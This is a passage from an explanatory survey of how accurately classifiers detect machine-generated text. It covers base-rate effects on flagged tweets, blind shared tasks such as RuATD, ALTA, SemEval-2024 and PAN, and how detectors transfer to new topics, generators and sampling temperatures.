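Half the tweets in the TweepFake test set are from bots. The SVM detected 86.9% of the bot tweets and wrongly flagged 24.6% of the human ones. If a moderator applied it to 10,000 tweets, 5% of them machine-written, then at the same rates it would flag about 435 machine-written tweets and 2,340 human ones.

- Of the 500 machine tweets, it flags about 435.
- Of the 9,500 human tweets, it flags about 2,337.
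- Of the 2,772 flagged tweets, 16% are machine-written.

People wrote five out of six of the flagged tweets. RoBERTa does better, with a recall of 90.2% and a false positive rate of 11.0% in the published article, but only 30% of the tweets it flags are machine-written.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a tweet is machine-written by recall divided by the false positive rate. This ratio is 3.5 for the SVM and 8.2 for RoBERTa. The odds before the flag are 1 to 19, so even a flag from RoBERTa raises them to only about 8 to 19.

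Accuracy doesn't show this. The SVM would be 76% accurate on the same stream, while a program that labelled every tweet human would be 95% accurate but detect no generated tweets.

#### OpenAI's 99.9%

OpenAI did not show how it derived its 2019 estimate that a deployed detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy, but the figures are reasonable for a large platform. The table gives the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. In the last three rows, the detector is equally accurate on human-written and machine-written texts.

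| Detector | 5% machine text | 1% machine text | 0.1% machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweepFake SVM | 16% | 3% | 0.4% |
| TweepFake RoBERTa | 30% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 95% accurate | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 99.9% accurate | 98% | 91% | 50% |
| 99.99% accurate | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

The 95% row is close to the "low to mid-90s" accuracy that OpenAI gave for the methods of 2019. If one text in a thousand is machine-written, about 98% of the texts that a detector with 95% accuracy flags would actually be human-written. Even at 99.9% accuracy, about half of the flagged texts would be human-written.

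Developers can improve these figures by raising the classifier's threshold, but it will then miss more machine text. With a threshold that flags only 0.5% of human tweets, the SVM would catch about 22% of bot tweets, and 70% of its flags would be correct in a stream with 5% machine text. At the same false-positive rate, RoBERTa would catch about 48%, and 83% of its flags would be correct. Both estimates again assume that each class's scores follow a bell curve, and they depend on the extreme ends of the curves, where that assumption is least reliable.

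Checking such a threshold takes a lot of human-written text. TweepFake's test set has about 1,280 human tweets, so a false positive rate of 0.5% means six or seven errors, and the true rate could be half or twice that. If a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. It would therefore have to classify 3,000 texts without error to demonstrate 99.9% accuracy, and 30,000 to demonstrate 99.99%. OpenAI's test files hold 5,000 human texts for each problem, which is enough to test its 99.9% target but not its 99.99% target.

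## Blind test sets and text from unseen generators

Researchers who split their own data can leak information without noticing, so a score is more convincing when someone else holds the test labels. In a shared task, many teams build detectors for the same problem, and the organisers score them all on hidden labels. Word-count systems have competed with neural ones in several such tasks since 2022, finishing last in one and ahead of most neural entries in another. Most of the machine text in these tasks comes from models later than GPT-2, so the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-2.

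### What a blind test prevents

Organisers publish labelled texts for training and often a second set for development. For the test, some release unlabelled texts and collect each team's answers. Others collect the teams' programs and run them themselves. PAN, a long-running series of tasks on authorship, uses the second method, so its entrants never see the test texts.

RuATD 2022, a task on Russian text, used the first method. *Findings of the The RuATD Shared Task 2022 on Artificial Text Detection* (Shamardina, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a training set of 130,000 texts, a development set of 21,000 and two test sets of 32,000 each. Teams could check their answers against the public test set during the competition. The final ranking used the private test set, to which each team could submit at most three times.

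The second, private test set limits how much picking the best of many submissions inflates a team's score. If a team submits 100 versions of a detector to the public leaderboard, all with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the best will score about 0.6 points above 80% on 32,000 texts. On the private set, the best of three submissions will score only about 0.2 points above it.

A blind test stops teams from tuning on the test labels or reporting only their luckiest run. It doesn't correct flaws in the data, because the organisers usually draw the training and test texts from the same collection. For example, Nguyen, Naing and Joshi (2023), in *Stacking the Odds*, studied the 2023 task of the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) and found legal language such as "court of appeals" among the most frequent phrases in the training, validation and test texts. Legal words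 were a sign of a human author in the training data, so a detector that had only learned to recognise law reports could have done well on the blind test too.

Even when the labels are hidden, an entrant could cheat by searching the web for each test text and labeling any that appear there as human. RuATD banned this and asked teams to publish their systems and review one another's.

### Last place on short Russian texts

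The RuATD organisers supplied a baseline built on word counts. They reduced 50,000 TF-IDF features to 5,000 with singular value decomposition, which merges features that tend to rise and fall together, and then trained a logistic regression on the result. The baseline ranked below all 30 entries on the private test set.

| System | Accuracy, private test set |
|---|---|
| Best entry | 83.0% |
| BERT baseline | 79.7% |
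| Crowdworkers | 66.7% |
| TF-IDF baseline | 64.2% |

Only 12 entries beat the BERT baseline, and all 12 used fine-tuned BERT-family models. Some teams added features such as lexical richness, punctuation or TF-IDF values for word classes, but Shamardina and colleagues found that these helped little. None of the three best systems used them.

Thirteen models generated the machine texts, and four of them belong to the GPT-2 family: ruGPT2-Large and the small, medium and large versions of ruGPT3, which their developer, Sber, released under names ending in "based_on_gpt2". All four were trained on Russian text, so they differ from OpenAI's models. The other nine are translation models and versions of T5 and BART, two families of networks that turn one text into another. The organisers didn't report accuracy by generator.

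The low score probably has more to do with the texts than with the generators. About 83% of the dataset consists of translations, paraphrases, simplifications and summaries, together with human texts for comparison. A paraphrase keeps most of its source's content and often many of the same words, so word counts provide little evidence of which text was generated. The texts are also short, averaging 31 words. The best systems scored over 95% on texts longer than 23 words, which make up about a quarter of the total, so they can't have scored much above 79% on the rest. Russian makes the task harder still because each word has many endings, so counting whole words spreads the evidence over more columns.

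In a second task, teams had to name the generator. The TF-IDF baseline scored 44.3% and BERT scored 59.8%. The organisers' description implies that half the texts were human here too. If so, the TF-IDF baseline did worse than answering "human" every time, which would have scored 50%.

### A small drop and a large rise

The ALTA task provided 18,000 labelled excerpts averaging about 35 words, half written by humans and half generated by T5 and various GPT models. Liyanage and Buscaldi tested their voting and stacking ensembles on a fifth of this labelled data. Their paper gives no official blind-test score for any of the classical systems, so it doesn't show whether, or by how much, classifiers that use word counts lose accuracy on ALTA's blind test.

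On the same split, the classical systems had F1 scores between 84 and 92, while most of the fine-tuned neural detectors scored between 93 and 98. BERT-base was the exception, scoring 90.8, slightly below the best classical ensemble. That ensemble reached 91.6 even though Liyanage and Buscaldi had deleted the stop words.

In their neural entry, Nguyen and colleagues stacked four pretrained models (ALBERT, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and XLNet), with logistic regression as the final classifier. The ensemble scored 96.94% on a held-out tenth of the labelled data and 95.55% on the 2,000 official test texts. A drop of 1.4 points on test sets of this size would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so the ensemble may have overfitted slightly, or the official texts may have been slightly harder.

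The change went in the opposite direction in SemEval-2024 Task 8. *NewbieML at SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Tran and Tran, 2024) describes a stack of an SVM, boosted trees and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a text by a vote among the training texts most similar to it. These are classical algorithms, but their input was the output of Longformer, a pretrained network for long texts, rather than word counts. The stack finished 36th of 137 with 84.4% (84.31% in the paper's abstract). The winner scored 96.9%, and the organisers' RoBERTa baseline scored 88.5%.

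The same system had scored only 70.3% on the development set. The machine texts in its training data came from ChatGPT, Dolly, Cohere's model and an older OpenAI model. Those in the development set all came from a fifth generator, BLOOMz, whereas the test set included the generators from the training data and added GPT-4.

| | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts caught | 45.7% | 95.1% |
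| Human texts flagged | 5.0% | 27.4% |

The detector missed more than half of the BLOOMz texts but caught nearly all the machine texts in the test. The false positive rate rose from 5% to 27%. This rate doesn't depend on the generator, so the human texts must have changed too, which overall accuracy doesn't show.

The development set was also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. On it, logistic regression alone scored 67.7% and the nearest-neighbour classifier alone scored 54.9%, but on the test set nearest-neighbour was slightly ahead, at 82.4% to 81.6%. The full stack beat the SVM alone by only 0.4 percentage points.

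### Near the top on news and essays

Word-count classifiers did much better at PAN. In the 2024 task, each system received two news articles, one by a person and one by a language model, and had to identify the human one. The organisers had GPT-4-Turbo summarise 1,359 real articles, and 13 models then wrote new articles from the summaries. Lorenz, Aygüler and colleagues (2024), in *BaselineAvengers at PAN 2024*, entered naive Bayes, logistic regression and a linear SVM on word counts. They scored each pair by averaging the probability that the first text was human and the probability that the second was not.

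PAN ranks systems by the mean of five measures, including AUC and F1. "Correct pairs" in the table is PAN's version of accuracy, which gives partial credit for undecided cases.

| System | Mean score | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.969 | 97.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.965 | 96.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.958 | 97.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.956 | 97.5% |
| Median of all submissions | 0.889 | 88.7% |

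Binoculars, the strongest of the organisers' baselines, is a zero-shot detector that compares the probabilities two language models assign to a text. It was much less robust than the word-count SVM when the organisers disguised the machine texts, for example by changing the character encoding or cutting them to 35 words. Across ten such variants, the SVM had a median score of 0.969 and a minimum of 0.832, compared with 0.844 and 0.342 for Binoculars.

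Naive Bayes did surprisingly well here, even though it had the lowest accuracy of the three in Lorenz and colleagues' own validation, with 87.4% on raw counts and 77% on TF-IDF values. Choosing between two texts only requires ranking them, so a badly placed threshold doesn't affect the choice.

For the same reason, the validation and blind scores can't be used to measure how much accuracy dropped. The size of the validation set is also unclear. The scores supposedly come from 100 samples, but 87.4% isn't a possible score on 100 texts, so each sample probably contained several texts. If a sample was one human article with its 13 machine versions, a program that always answered "machine" would have scored 92.9%, about the same as the SVM's 93.2%.

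The words that separated the classes were very different from the pronouns that GPT-2 overuses. "Significant", "importance", "emphasized" and "despite" indicated machine-generated text, while "told", "got", "ago" and the days of the week indicated human writing. The weekdays may be partly an artefact of the data, because the output of a model writing from a summary can't include the day something happened unless the summary mentions it.

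#### PAN 2025

The 2025 task required systems to classify single texts, which included essays, fiction and news. The generators included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Some test texts came from models absent from the training data, some imitated particular authors, and some had been disguised. Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) report scores in *StylOch at PAN* for their own system, the organisers' TF-IDF baseline and the winning system.

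| System | Hidden validation set | Test, no disguise | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.899 |
| TF-IDF baseline | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.856 |
| Ochab and colleagues | 0.933 | 0.921 | 0.844 |

These are again means of several measures, and the final score averages over all the test collections, including the disguised ones. In that evaluation, the baseline flagged 12.8% of human texts as machine-written and missed 15.3% of machine texts. The winner flagged 9.4% and missed 10.8%, which is better but still far from reliable.

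Ochab and colleagues trained boosted trees on more than 500,000 texts from seven public collections, using several thousand frequencies of words, word classes and grammatical relations as features. Despite the additional training data and richer features, the trees scored below the plain TF-IDF baseline at every stage. The team left most of the trees' settings untuned.

From the undisguised test to the final score, the winner dropped 9.2 points, the TF-IDF baseline 8.4 and the trees 7.7. The word-count baseline was therefore no more sensitive to the harder collections than the winner.

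### Overfitting or different texts

A detector may score lower on new texts because it overfitted, in which case it would do worse even on fresh texts from the same source, or because the new texts differ in topic, genre or generator. The table lists the cases with scores before and after the switch to new texts. Changes are in percentage points, or in hundredths for AUC and PAN's mean score, so they are comparable only within a test.

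| Test | Detector | Before | After | Change | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTA 2023, accuracy | Neural ensemble | 96.9% | 95.6% | −1.4 | Nothing intended |
| SemEval-2024, accuracy | Stack on Longformer features | 70.3% | 84.4% | +14.1 | Generators and human texts |
| PAN 2025, undisguised | TF-IDF baseline | 0.971 | 0.940 | −3.1 | Probably some generators |
| PAN 2025, final | TF-IDF baseline | 0.971 | 0.856 | −11.5 | Generators and disguises |
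| PAN 2025, final | Winner | 0.979 | 0.899 | −8.0 | Generators and disguises |
| Essays, AUC | Logistic regression | 0.958 | 0.895 | −6.2 | Topic |
| Essays, AUC | DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.995 | −0.1 | Topic |
| Abstracts, accuracy | Logistic regression | 85.6% | 79.5% | −6.0 | Separate test set |
| Abstracts, accuracy | DistilBERT | 90.0% | 90.5% | +0.5 | Separate test set |

ALTA comes closest to measuring overfitting alone, and the drop in score there is small. In PAN 2025, the winner scored higher on the undisguised test than on the validation set, while the TF-IDF baseline scored 3 points lower, so the test texts were not harder for every method. The most likely reason for the baseline's drop is that part of the vocabulary it had learned didn't carry over to the test texts.

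#### One new essay topic

The essay rows isolate the effect of a new topic. *A Comparative Study of ML Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Essays* (Nechita and Raschip, 2025) used about 167,000 texts, mostly school essays by students and by models including GPT-4, Claude and Llama. It kept one assignment, on car-free cities, out of training. The validation set contained unseen essays on the other assignments. A detector that had only memorised its training texts would already have scored badly on those, so the further loss on the new assignment is mostly due to the topic.

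They then set each threshold so that it flagged 0.5% of human texts in the validation set, and applied it to the new topic.

| Detector | AUC, known topics | AUC, new topic | Machine essays caught, new topic | Human essays flagged, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.996 | 0.995 | 83.7% | 0.03% |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.872 | 69.5% | 12.0% |
| Logistic regression, runs of 1–3 tokens | 0.958 | 0.895 | 49.8% | 0.8% |
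| Boosted trees, single tokens | 0.934 | 0.820 | 35.7% | 2.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.675 | 0.772 | 40.3% | 0.1% |

DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, clearly did best, and it lost hardly any accuracy even without extra training on general web text. Logistic regression missed half the machine essays but kept its false positive rate below 1%. The recurrent network ranked texts better on known topics but flagged 12% of the human essays on the new topic, so logistic regression would be the safer of the two for a teacher.

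Nechita and Raschip also ran a linear classifier on the same single tokens as the boosted trees. It scored slightly higher than the trees on known topics (0.940 against 0.934) and beat them by more on the new one (0.857 against 0.820), which is consistent with the earlier evidence that trees handle sparse counts badly.

#### ChatGPT abstracts

The test on abstracts is much smaller. Parimanoharan and Nawarathna (2025), in *Assessing Classical Machine Learning and Transformer-based Approaches for Detecting AI-Generated Research Text*, collected 250 abstracts published before 2010 and had GPT-3.5 write 250 more. Their logistic regression used word counts, TF-IDF values and word classes. DistilBERT beat it by about 4 points in the first evaluation and by 11 on a separate test set of about 200 texts.

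The 6-point drop for logistic regression could be chance, since a gap of that size is within the usual margin of error if the first score came from about 100 texts. One hybrid of BERT and n-gram counts fell from 90.7% to 53.3%, which is too large a drop to be chance. It had a feature for every run of one to four words but only a few hundred training texts, so severe overfitting is plausible, though a programming error, such as building a new vocabulary for the test texts, would have the same effect. A majority vote of the three best models scored 84.4%, below DistilBERT alone.

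#### A new genre or dataset

Performance drops further when the test data differs more from the training data. Ochab and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which they trained their style-based trees on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, then tested them on reviews and news. The F1 was 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the highest-ranked system on that benchmark.

Neural detectors can also score lower on text from a new collection. In *Enhancing AI Text Detection with Frozen Pretrained Encoders and Ensemble Learning*, Pudasaini, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) trained six of them on the PAN 2025 data and tested them on PAN's validation set and on 3,000 texts from another 2025 competition. DeBERTa's F1 fell from 0.977 to 0.808, and Longformer's from 0.958 to 0.838. Their best ensemble on the PAN data fell from 0.989 to 0.832, so combining detectors raised the scores without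 making them much more stable. DeBERTa's near-perfect transfer to a new essay topic therefore doesn't mean it would transfer equally well to a new collection.

### OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on models from 2024

Researchers still benchmark against the RoBERTa detector that OpenAI trained on GPT-2 text in 2019. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) tested it in *OpenTuringBench* on news articles by seven open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Machine-generated texts make up seven-eighths of the main test set. The false positive rates in the table's last column are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

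| Test texts | F1 | Machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature close to 0 | 0.866 | 76.7% | about 3% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.630 | 46.2% | about 4% |
| Temperature 1.0 | 0.218 | 12.3% | about 3% |

Labelling every text "machine" would give an F1 of 0.933, higher than the detector's 0.866, because so few of the texts are human. The detector's strength is its low false positive rate, but it does poorly on text generated at a high temperature. It detects three-quarters of the texts generated at a temperature near zero, where a model almost always picks its most probable word, but only one in eight at 1.0. GPT-2 detectors were similarly sensitive to changes in the sampling method.

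The detector had an F1 of 0.724 on essays and 0.887 on text from a model outside the benchmark's training set. These scores can't be ranked against the news scores. The essay test has no human texts, so its F1 depends only on the share of machine essays the detector caught, which was 57%. The test on the new model has about equal numbers of human and machine texts.

These figures may not describe the 2019 detector in its original state. La Cava and Tagarelli write that they fine-tuned detectors of this type on their own training set for 10 epochs, or passes through the data. But the same detector had an F1 of 0.990 at identifying which of the seven models, or a person, had written each text, and a detector that can do that should easily tell human from machine text. One explanation is that they retrained it for identifying the author and used the original version for the binary test. In that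 case, the table shows how a GPT-2 detector performs on text from models five years newer.

Retraining helps on familiar data. After Pudasaini and colleagues fine-tuned the same detector on the PAN 2025 texts, its F1 was 0.963 on PAN's validation set but 0.796 on the other competition's texts. OpenTuringBench doesn't include a detector based on word counts, so its results can't show whether the change in temperature would have affected one less.

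### Whether newer models are easier for word counts

Surprisingly, the PAN results suggest that word counts separate newer models' text from human writing more easily than they separate GPT-2's pure samples from it. The GPT-2 figures are Fröhling and Zubiaga's TF-IDF results. The two sets of results can be roughly compared using AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random machine text above a random human one, because this is nearly the same task as picking the right text from a PAN pair.

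| Machine text | Human text | AUC or share of correct pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 13 newer models, PAN 2024 | News | 0.976 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, top-k | Web pages | 0.972 |
| Newer models, known topics | Mostly school essays | 0.958 |
| Newer models, new topic | School essays | 0.895 |
| Newer models, PAN 2025 final | Essays, fiction, news | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, pure sampling | Web pages | 0.787 |

All four results for newer models, including the one with disguised texts, are higher than the result for GPT-2's pure samples. This is to be expected, because GPT-2 learned only to continue web pages, and pure sampling reproduces the word frequencies it learned, including those of rare words. Developers train chat models further to give helpful, polished answers, which makes the models use words such as "significant" unusually often. People also tend to run these models at settings that favour probable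 words, much as top-k sampling did for GPT-2.

The comparison isn't controlled, however. The two classes in OpenAI's dataset match unusually well in topic and style, whereas a PAN article written from a summary differs from a reporter's article in ways unrelated to the model, such as not mentioning weekdays. Length and format matter too. The PAN 2025 training texts average about 620 words, and PAN 2024's paired format removes topic differences that would confuse a detector given single texts. On RuATD's very short texts, a classifier using word counts scored only 64%, though many of those generators were closer to GPT-2's generation than to today's chat models.

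The two TF-IDF detectors of 2026 mentioned earlier also suggest that results depend on the data, with 98% in cross-validation on a single collection and 83% on new topics. Two recent benchmarks suggest that detectors of all kinds do even worse in realistic conditions. *EvoBench* (2025) tested 14 detection methods as developers updated their language models, and all 14 had trouble with the updated models' text. *TSM-Bench*, by Quaremba and colleagues (2026), tested detectors on the kinds of editing people do on Wikipedia and found average accuracy 10% to 40% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Detectors trained only on generic machine text had learned superficial traces of it and did not transfer to the editing tasks.

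Long, unedited answers from chat models are probably easier to detect than GPT-2 text, but this is because of how developers train and run these models, not because they are worse at imitating people. A fair test would have a recent model, before its chat training, continue web pages with pure sampling, and then run the same TF-IDF classifier on text of the same length. Detection accuracy fell from GPT-2's 124M model to its 1.5B model, so such text would probably be harder to detect from word counts than anything in OpenAI's dataset.
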